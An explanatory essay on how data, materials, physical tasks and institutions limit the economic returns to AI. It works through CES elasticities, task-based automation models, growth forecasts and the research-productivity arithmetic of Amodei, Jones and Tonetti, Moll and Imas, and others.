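# How AI could loosen the limits that data, materials and institutions place on what intelligence can produce

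## Intelligence as one input among several

Intelligence is one of several inputs to production. Growing food, building a power station or finding a drug also takes data, materials, equipment, time, and institutions that let people act. Where these are scarce, more intelligence adds little. This is an old observation in economics, but AI has made it a practical question because the supply of intelligence now grows far faster than the supply of most other inputs. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much the slower-growing inputs will limit what AI can produce, and for how long.

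One answer that economists have since taken up comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that other factors will at first heavily limit what intelligence can do, but that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" them, though never completely, and with physical laws as an absolute limit. His short-run claim is ordinary economics, since scarce inputs hold back output. The claim that intelligence will loosen the scarcity is a forecast about invention, investment and politics, and the evidence for it has to come from cases.

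Amodei's company sells AI, which is a reason to check his forecast carefully. He raises the problem himself, writing that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits.

### Amodei's framework

The essay supposes a "powerful AI" that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, operates laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in the five to ten years after it arrives.

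Amodei rejects two extreme views of what superior intelligence would do. The first is that it would build on itself and transform the world within days or even seconds. He objects that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. The second is that missing data or social friction already sets the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this worry seriously, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems where a large group of very able people would speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

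He proposes looking for the truth in between by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He compares this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from another pilot once it has run out of planes.

Amodei guesses that five factors limit what intelligence can produce. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and each experiment often builds on the one before, so a project may have a minimum length that more intelligence can't shorten. The second is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is the intrinsic complexity of some systems. When three bodies orbit one another, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so the reach of a forecast increases only with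 the logarithm of its precision. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days. The fourth is human constraints, meaning laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. One of Amodei's examples is supersonic flight, which worked technically but had much less impact than it might have because of regulation or misplaced fears. The fifth is physical law. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how much computation fits into a given space.

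The list is uneven. Amodei describes physical laws as a starker version of the point about speed, while materials and equipment have no entry of their own, though they matter a great deal in manufacturing.

The argument depends mostly on timescale. An obstacle that looks fixed this year may give way over ten years: researchers might use cell cultures to answer questions that now require live animals, build a larger particle accelerator, or help to improve the clinical trial system. In biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would speed up the major discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments and new instruments must go through a certain number of rounds, each with its own delay, however many projects run in parallel.

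The supply of intelligence has grown quickly since then. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI systems write most of the code at the major AI companies, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that by November 2026 they were overtaking people in one domain after another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he dated a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026 and attributed it mainly to AI's growing ability to build its own successors.

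In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei foresaw such a loop but expected its effect to be smaller than readers might imagine, since factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the pace of science outside AI. The acceleration of 2026 makes intelligence more plentiful, which is when the other inputs matter most, but it does not test his prediction.

### What economists mean by a bottleneck

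A production function gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the others stay the same. Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence" apply this idea to thinking. They measure how much a little more intelligence speeds up or improves a result when nothing else changes.

Two inputs are complements when each needs the other to be useful, and substitutes when one can stand in for the other. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which a person could do remotely, and physical tasks, which need a body or a machine on site. Schooling is one of their examples of complements. AI might write better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a working classroom, and past some point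 better materials stop helping. A human writer and a language model that can both draft the same letter are substitutes.

The cost share of an input is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. When buyers spend efficiently, it also measures marginal returns, so a 1% increase in an input with a cost share of 30% raises output by about 0.3%. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives the equivalent for laboratories, where slightly better machines speed up progress in proportion to their share of the research budget. The rule holds only for small changes and can be badly wrong for large ones.

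A bottleneck is an input so scarce relative to the others that adding more of the others raises output very little. The same input can therefore be a bottleneck in one setting and not in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems that help to improve AI, lists human labour, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks. Whether any of them is one depends on how complementary the inputs are.

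### One formula for two inputs

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which users change the ratio in which they use two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of data relative to intelligence leads users to cut the ratio of data to intelligence by about 5%. If σ is 2, they cut it by nearly 20%.

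The standard formula with a constant σ is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". For intelligence I and data D it reads:

Y = [a·I^ρ + (1 − a)·D^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, a is a weight between 0 and 1 that represents the importance of intelligence, and ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ. Kording and Marinescu use the same formula with a physical input in place of data, and models of economic growth extend it to many tasks at once.

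Three values of σ are useful reference points. At σ = 0, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, so the scarcer one sets the output and extra units of the other add nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = I^a·D^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas form. Output is then zero if either input is missing, but if both are present, it grows without limit as either one grows. At infinite σ, the inputs are perfect substitutes, Y = a·I + (1 − a)·D, and enough intelligence can make up for having no data. With equal weights, the three cases give the minimum, the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean of the two inputs, as Jones notes of the same family of formulas.

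The threshold is σ = 1. Below it, every input is essential, and increasing one input alone without limit gives only finite output. In the table, the inputs have equal weights, data stays at 1, and intelligence rises from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1 in every row.

| σ | Relation between the inputs | Output at I = 100 | Output with unlimited I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.98 | 2 |
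| 0.8 | Weaker complements | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 | Cobb–Douglas | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | Substitutes | 30.25 | No ceiling |
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | No ceiling |

Kording and Marinescu use this parameter to explain why economists and AI experts misunderstand each other. People who expect mild effects implicitly assume a σ below one between intelligence and the physical world, while those who expect something like a singularity assume a σ above one. This explanation helps, but two people who both call intelligence and data complements can still differ eightfold on how much intelligence alone can produce, because moving σ from 0.5 to 0.8 in the table raises the ceiling from 2 to 16.

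### A hundred times the intelligence

The row for σ = 1/2 is worth working through by hand. There ρ equals −1, and with equal weights the formula simplifies to:

Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/D)

When I and D are both 1, output is 1. If D stays at 1, doubling intelligence raises output to 1.33, ten units of intelligence raise it to 1.82, and a hundred raise it to 1.98. At a hundred units, the term 0.5/I has shrunk to 0.005 but 0.5/D is still 0.5, so even unlimited intelligence would raise output only to 2.

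The values of the two inputs change much more than output does. At I = 100, the marginal product of data is about 1.96 and that of intelligence is about 0.0002, a ratio of ten thousand to one. If the market pays each input its marginal product, the hundred units of intelligence together earn about 0.02 and the single unit of data earns 1.96. About 99% of the value therefore goes to data, up from half at the start. The marginal product of data has also risen nearly fourfold, from 0.5, which gives everyone a stronger reason to find more data.

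The rule about cost shares fails here. Suppose an analyst saw half of all spending go to intelligence at the start and assumed that share would hold. The analyst would forecast ten times the output from a hundred times the intelligence, as in the Cobb–Douglas row. But with σ at one half, output less than doubles.

A hundredfold increase is plausible. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. At that pace, a fixed budget buys a hundred times as much in a little over three years. US capital input would grow by about 12% in that time at its 1987–2024 rate of 3.4% a year. In Kording and Marinescu's model, though, intelligence can rise less than in proportion to computing power, so a hundred times as much AI may provide less than a hundred times as much intelligence. This is a separate reason for returns to fall.

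The weak point is the value of σ. Kording and Marinescu base theirs on an estimate for labour and capital in manufacturing, which is a sensible placeholder but doesn't measure how intelligence and physical inputs combine. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports a direct attempt to estimate σ for one industry, AI research, where the inputs are researchers' labour and computing power. The result depended on how the second input was counted. When the formula used the amount of research computing, σ came out at 2.58, well into the range of substitutes. When it used the number of experiments at the frontier instead, labour and experiments came out as strong complements. According to the paper, much of the variation in its data also comes from firms scaling up their training over time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

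### Hard limits, costs and delays

The worked example holds data fixed at one unit. Real inputs differ in whether they can grow and what it takes to increase them, and calling them all "bottlenecks" hides those differences.

Physical law sets some limits that neither money nor time can change, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Other limits can be loosened with money. Physicists who are short of collision data, for example, could have more of it if someone paid for a larger accelerator. A third kind of limit is a delay that nobody can shorten, as when a cell culture needs another week. A tenfold budget would buy ten cultures at once, but the first result would still take a week.

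Most practical cases involve several limits at once. A particle accelerator, for example, costs money and takes years to build. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that a new cure has to be discovered, manufactured and approved by regulators before it can be distributed to patients. By his account, COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote places decades after a vaccine became available. A brilliant AI scientist shortens discovery but may do much less to shorten the later steps.

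Amodei described the spread of AI through the economy in similar terms, as "fast, but not infinitely fast". A large company that wants a new coding tool has to take it through legal review, security and compliance, and then explain it to thousands of developers. Such delays can cost AI companies money. Data centres take a year or two to build, so an AI company has to order computing power long before it knows its revenue. Amodei said that a firm that ordered too much could go bankrupt if its growth forecast was off by a single year.

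If the two extreme views Amodei rejects are wrong, they are wrong about costs and delays. People who expect the world to change in days assume that these are negligible, while people who expect almost no effect assume that they are hard limits. Amodei's forecast requires that costs and delays make up a large part of what now holds intelligence back, and that intelligence is good at reducing them.

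In the two-input formula, success could mean either a larger D or a higher σ. A new instrument that produces more data, for instance, would raise D. Kording and Marinescu allow for a higher σ when they suggest that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, so that intelligence can replace what it used to depend on. Either change would lift output above the ceiling of 2, but the formula does not determine how many years that would take.

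## How tasks left to people limit growth

The two-input formula treats intelligence as a single quantity, but machines take over work one task at a time. Economists therefore study automation with a task model, in which output requires many different tasks, each done by people or machines. The model tracks which tasks still need people and how fast that set shrinks, so unlike the two-input formula, it can produce forecasts with dates.

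### The task model

William Baumol described the basic problem in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). A concert needs as many musicians as it ever did, while a factory needs fewer workers each decade. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts get more expensive relative to factory goods, and the slow-improving parts of the economy take up a growing share of total spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Michael Kremer modeled production as a series of tasks in which a failure at any one can ruin the value of the rest. He named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

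*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models AI as a form of automation. In the model, tasks that are hard to improve can hold growth down, but growth can also become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The two Joneses are Benjamin Jones, who also wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, and Charles Jones of Stanford University.

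In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford fit a task model to more than seventy years of US data. The model combines a fixed set of tasks through the CES formula with σ below one, so every task is essential. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper per unit. Suppose a machine rents for $40 an hour and completes four units of a task, while a worker earns $30 an hour and completes two. The machine costs $10 per unit and the worker $15, so the firm automates the task. If the machine completed only two units an hour, it would cost $20 per unit and the firm would keep the worker.

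As machines improve and wages rise, machines become cheaper than people for more tasks, so the automation share (the fraction of tasks that machines do) grows. The tasks left to people tend to become weak links, essential tasks that lag behind the others and limit total output.

Jones and Tonetti simplify by keeping the set of tasks fixed. They treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling the soil with an ox and plough instead of hand tools, and later with a satellite-guided tractor. Their model leaves out entirely new products.

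### What unlimited productivity would add

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. The CES formula adds up one term for each task:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = terms for the perfected tasks + terms for all other tasks

With σ below one, the exponent is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. In a competitive market, each group's fraction of the sum equals its cost share. If the perfected tasks have a cost share of s, the sum falls to 1 − s of what it was. Solving for output gives the ceiling:

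New output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti first apply this to software, which accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by only 0.9% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value. They then consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, and assume it earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in this work would multiply GDP by 1.5^(3/7), a gain of about 19% (they report 18%). If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95% of total cost, the remaining 5% would limit output to 20^(3/7), or about 3.6, times its old level.

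| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.50 times | 20 times |
| 0.61 | 1.03 times | 1.89 times | 108 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.38 times | 8,000 times |

The software column hardly changes with σ because software is a small sector. In the last column, where people do only 5% of the work, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 makes the ceiling 30 times higher.

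Under the formula, displaced workers also stay idle. In the cognitive example, these workers earn half of all labour income. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, labour in those tasks would double. At σ = 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%, even with no new machines. So the ceiling applies to gains from better machines alone, and an economy can exceed it by moving people or building more capital.

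Kording and Marinescu reach a similar result in their model of intelligence and physical tasks. More AI only brings output closer to a limit, which they call saturation, while more physical capital raises the limit. Because AI gets cheaper faster than machinery, firms automate intelligence tasks first and people move towards physical jobs. In their baseline simulation, wages at first rise with automation and then fall.

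### The evidence for weak links

Jones and Tonetti infer σ across tasks from the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole, which economists have studied far more. When machines get cheaper, firms can shift spending between existing tasks and also automate new ones. The capital–labour estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first, so it should be lower. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the capital–labour elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and they choose 0.3 for tasks.

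Other modellers choose higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that growth models of AI use a task elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, based on the same kind of capital–labour estimates, and its own baseline is 0.61. If Jones and Tonetti are right that these estimates are upper bounds, such models understate how much weak links limit growth. Jones and Tonetti may themselves have moved to a lower value, since Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, gives their σ as 0.2.

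The other evidence is the share of income that computers earn. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and the price of computing has collapsed. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, buyers would have increased their use by more than enough to offset the lower price, and computing's share of income would have grown. The share did rise during the dot-com boom, from about 3.7% of private business income to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to about 3.0%. Falling prices outweighed growing use, which is consistent with σ below one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix (a table of numbers), which a computer can do almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

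This is decent evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, which made certain tasks very cheap and left the rest to people. It is weaker evidence about AI that takes over those remaining tasks. In the task model, improving a machine at its existing tasks lowers its share of income, while giving it new tasks raises that share. An AI that could choose the matrix would do both. The income data also come from a 2024 release, before most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

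### How much automation has added since 1950

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti first had to work out how much past growth came from automation. They looked at growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of additional labour and capital. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch. A firm changes over when the machine's cost has just fallen to the worker's, so on that day it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti express this as:

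Productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's cost share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

For private business the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs. The baseline of −0.1, which covers human improvement and all other sources of growth, is about zero. The data already exclude the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti ask readers to imagine a graduate of today and one from 1950 inverting a matrix by hand, and they doubt that today's graduate would do it much better.

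They then calculate what would have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines improved at the same pace. The machines' share of income would have kept shrinking, as that of computers has since 2000, until further improvement hardly affected total income. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The figure is 28% for agriculture and 57% for motor vehicles, where the calculation freezes automation in 1987. On this account, growth came mostly from extending machines to more tasks, and much less from improving them at tasks they already did.

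The calculation depends heavily on how fast automation advanced, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the share of tasks automated in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks still done by people each year.

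Halving that rate nearly eliminates the result. Baseline growth rises from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, which accounts for almost all productivity growth, and the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. Since their method yields only lower bounds, automation could still have mattered a great deal, but the accounting would no longer show it. The loss also depends on σ. At 0.1 it is 57% of productivity growth, and at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

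The figures have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at at least 5 points a year. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The 87% figure comes from the March draft, which carries a warning that the numbers may change.

### Two simulated futures

The forecasting model adds a feedback loop in which automation raises output, part of that output pays for research, and research improves machines, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two settings. One assumes that the historical trend in private business continues, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The other assumes that the whole economy matches the record of the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

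Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run cases for each setting. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears, the result depends on the strength of the feedback.

With the private business setting, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. The three long-run cases look almost the same for 75 years, so knowing that machines would one day do everything would not help predict growth this century.

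If machines improve everywhere at the pace of computers, the model has growth passing 6% by 2030 and approaching 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies, since it includes no limits on energy, land or materials. The useful result is that weak links delay the explosion for decades, even with such rapid improvement. In newer simulations, which Charles Jones showed in slides in May 2026, the slow scenario hardly changed, but growth in the fast one reached 13% by 2040.

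Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in one number, Φ (phi). Below 1 the feedback settles down, and above 1 it builds on itself until growth explodes. It is approximately:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth

The private business figures give a Φ of (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1, which puts the "ordinary" future almost exactly on the dividing line. The computer industry, which automates about 4% of its remaining human tasks each year, gives about 2. Plausible changes can push the ordinary future to either side of the line. With σ at 0.5, Φ is about 1.3, and even the ordinary future ends in an explosion. With half the automation rate, Φ is about 0.57, and Jones and Tonetti's formula for long-run growth gives only 1.3% a year. These calculations are rough, since Jones and Tonetti would have to refit the model's other parameters, but they suggest that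 the slow acceleration over the next few decades is a firmer result than anything the model implies about the long run.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on Charles Jones's essay. That conclusion fits the private business simulation but not the other one, where growth has roughly tripled by 2030.

### Objections to the slow forecasts

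Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Critics of Jones and Tonetti therefore accept much of the arithmetic but dispute its inputs.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors would focus on bottlenecks because fixing them is most profitable. This directed technical change could remove the weak links much sooner than the simulations imply.

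The objection identifies a real gap, but past automation already reflects some of the response to incentives that Coey asks for. Firms have always had a reason to automate expensive tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's method assumes that newly automated tasks had at least average labour costs. The measured automation rate of about 2% a year therefore already includes the effect of that incentive. Coey's argument requires AI to make the response stronger or faster than before. It may do so, because AI increases both the number of inventors and the reward for automating tasks.

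Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and that it assumes research will be as productive per unit of effort as in the past. It treats people and machines as pure substitutes within a task, although an AI tool might make a nurse or an electrician better at the task that holds output back. Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human labour force. They would help with any task they could do, but tasks that needed a human body or presence would remain weak links. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Davidson and colleagues have built one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes their model, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

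Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and that this will happen soon because general-purpose robots will match typical workers around the end of this decade. Jones expects people to keep some jobs for several decades, such as rewiring an old building or caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow.

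Much of this agrees with the model, in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. The disagreement is over the date, which Bayesian Investor bases on the trend of AI systems completing longer and longer computer tasks, assuming that physical work will follow. The post is wrong that σ would cease to matter. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits after 2030, and how far scarce energy holds back output depends on the elasticity between energy and everything else.

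Charles Jones points out that earlier predictions of this kind expected change too soon. More than 20 years have passed since the 2005 desert race that showed self-driving cars were possible. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Radiologists are now more numerous and better paid, because reading scans is only part of their job. Those systems were much narrower than current AI, so the record is a reason for caution about dates but doesn't settle the matter.

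In other models too, growth is much faster when AI can replace people completely than when it only assists them. RAND, a US research organisation, simulated both cases and found that annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher when AI could replace people. The median difference was 2.6 points.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress the uncertainty and decline to call it a forecast. They advise readers to think first about the size of the economy rather than its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year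 is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

Standard theory permits explosive growth, and Moll and Imas show that a souped-up version of an undergraduate model can produce it. They argue that double-digit growth would need five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
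- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively.

The second assumption is Baumol's point from the consumer's side. When machines make something very cheap, people may spend less on it in total and more on what stays scarce, such as land or another person's attention. GDP growth weights each product by how much people spend on it, so rapid progress in cheap products adds less and less to growth. Moll and Imas have the easier side of the argument because they need only one of the five assumptions to fail badly. But a brief burst of fast growth, unlike a lasting one, may not require the fifth assumption. In a model from Anthropic, growth reaches 15% with hardly any contribution from faster research.

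Moll has bet money on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he will pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within any one year by the end of 2033, and will otherwise receive $10,000. Andrew Ho took the same odds against Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, risking $200,000 against their combined $50,000. Imas isn't a party to the bet. The parties measure growth against the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

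At these odds, the bet favours MacAskill if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so he can take it while thinking he will probably lose. He would also lose if growth were 12%, even though that would refute Moll and Imas.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm. The paper describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Charles Jones went on leave from Stanford to join the institute, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. He also co-leads an advisory group on productivity and jobs for the US central bank. His employer has an interest in large estimates of what AI can do, although his best-known result on the subject is a reason to expect slower growth.

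| Scenario | Share of human tasks done with AI in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | +32.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity wherever people use it, does 90% of that work by itself, and creates no new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, above the 0.3 in Jones's paper with Tonetti. They take the 0.5 from a study of three broad groups of occupations and note that other estimates exceed one.

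In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32%, which exceeds the formula's ceiling. The tasks that AI performs there originally cost about 18% of GDP, so at σ = 0.5 even infinite productivity in them would raise output by only 22%. GDP rises further because the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI and many displaced workers move into other jobs.

The 15.4% growth rate is also temporary. In the model, AI spreads along an S-shaped curve, so this source of growth fades once most firms have adopted it. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out robots and progress in physical tasks. They state growth in logarithms, so 15.4% corresponds to an ordinary increase of nearly 17%, or about 16% per person, which would be just enough for MacAskill to win his bet.

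Faster research contributes very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since they omit some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that more than one of the economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technology. Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already fell short of the data.

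Moll and Imas's third assumption is that a shortage of buyers could hold growth back even where machines can produce more. The model excludes this possibility, but the extreme scenario shows how it might happen. Total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital income is 81% higher, and nearly 12% of workers are unemployed. Owners of capital would have to buy most of the additional output or invest in producing more. If they saved the money instead, and firms saw too few customers to justify new factories, GDP would fall short of what the machines could make. The model also leaves out the demand from building data centres, which adds to spending for as long as the building continues.

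## Returns to intelligence in research

The small gain from faster research in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios is an average across very different fields. A mathematician can work with little more than a computer, while a cancer biologist needs cells, animals, patients and years of waiting. Benjamin Jones built a model of research and development to compare such cases. It includes a formula for "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase he borrowed from Amodei.

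### Tasks, machines and a fixed budget

In the model, a laboratory wants to improve some outcome Z, which could be as narrow as finding the shape of one protein or as broad as lengthening human life. This takes many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, where "machines" covers AI but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The laboratory has a fixed budget, takes wages and machine prices as given and, like the firms in Jones and Tonetti's model, gives each task to whichever is cheaper. The pace of progress is:

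Pace = constant × Z^φ × [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Here r is how much of a task the laboratory gets done. The exponent φ (lower-case phi, unrelated to Jones and Tonetti's Φ) determines whether progress gets easier or harder as it accumulates. θ (theta) measures how strongly the tasks depend on each other. It has the same role as ρ in the two-input formula, so σ = 1/(1 − θ). At θ = 1 the tasks combine as an ordinary average, and strong performance on one makes up for weak performance on another. At θ = −1 (σ = 1/2) they combine as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values.

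To predict what AI will do for a field, then, one needs three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at them, and θ. The arithmetic gets simple if machines become unlimitedly good at their tasks. Let u be the fraction of the original budget that went to tasks the machines leave untouched. Then:

New pace / old pace = (1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

At θ = −1 the exponent is 2, so research speeds up by a factor of (1/u)². In US and OECD statistics, salaries make up about two thirds of research spending. If the other third all went to machines and they became infinitely good, u would be 2/3 and research would go 2.25 times as fast. But that third also pays for buildings, chemicals and electricity. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, u is 5/6 and research speeds up by 44%.

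AI can also take over some of the tasks people do. If it takes over 25% of them and perfects the whole non-labour third, u falls to 1/2 and research goes at most 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90%, u falls to 1/15 and the maximum is 225 times. The table also covers a stronger and a weaker dependence between tasks.

| What unlimited AI does | Budget untouched (u) | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
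| Half of the non-labour third | 5/6 | 1.3 times | 1.44 times | 1.7 times |
| The whole non-labour third | 2/3 | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| That third and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| That third and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 58 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

Large but finite improvements in machine intelligence can bring most of the gain that unlimited intelligence would. At θ = −1, machines that are ten times better at the non-labour third speed up research 1.68 times, and machines that are a hundred times better speed it up 2.04 times, compared with 2.25 times for unlimited intelligence. Research speeds up far more when machines take over more tasks than when they get better at the ones they already do.

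The limit of 225 is too high for most sciences, because it assumes that equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges also becomes infinitely good. Jones warns that such multiples are even harder to achieve when it doesn't. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks but leaves half of the non-labour tasks as they were, u is 7/30 and the limit drops to about 18. Even if AI did all the human work, the unchanged non-labour tasks, which make up a sixth of the budget, would cap the gain at 36.

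Jones defines AI as "transformative" if it accelerates research tenfold, which is also Amodei's guess for biology. At θ = −1, no level of intelligence can produce that acceleration until AI does about half of human researchers' tasks. If it does 60% of them, machines must also become roughly a hundred times more productive, and if it does 80%, about ten times. If half of the non-labour tasks are left untouched, the minimum share of human tasks rises from about half to nearly four fifths. Amodei's "country of geniuses" might pass either threshold because it can run laboratory equipment through a computer. Geniuses who could only think would reach the required share in some fields but not in others.

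Automating research does not guarantee that it speeds up. Jones considers machines that do half of all tasks for a third of the budget, and then spread to every other task with the same cost advantage. Research again speeds up by a factor of 2.25. If the machines were barely worth using in place of people, the laboratory would replace all its staff and work no faster.

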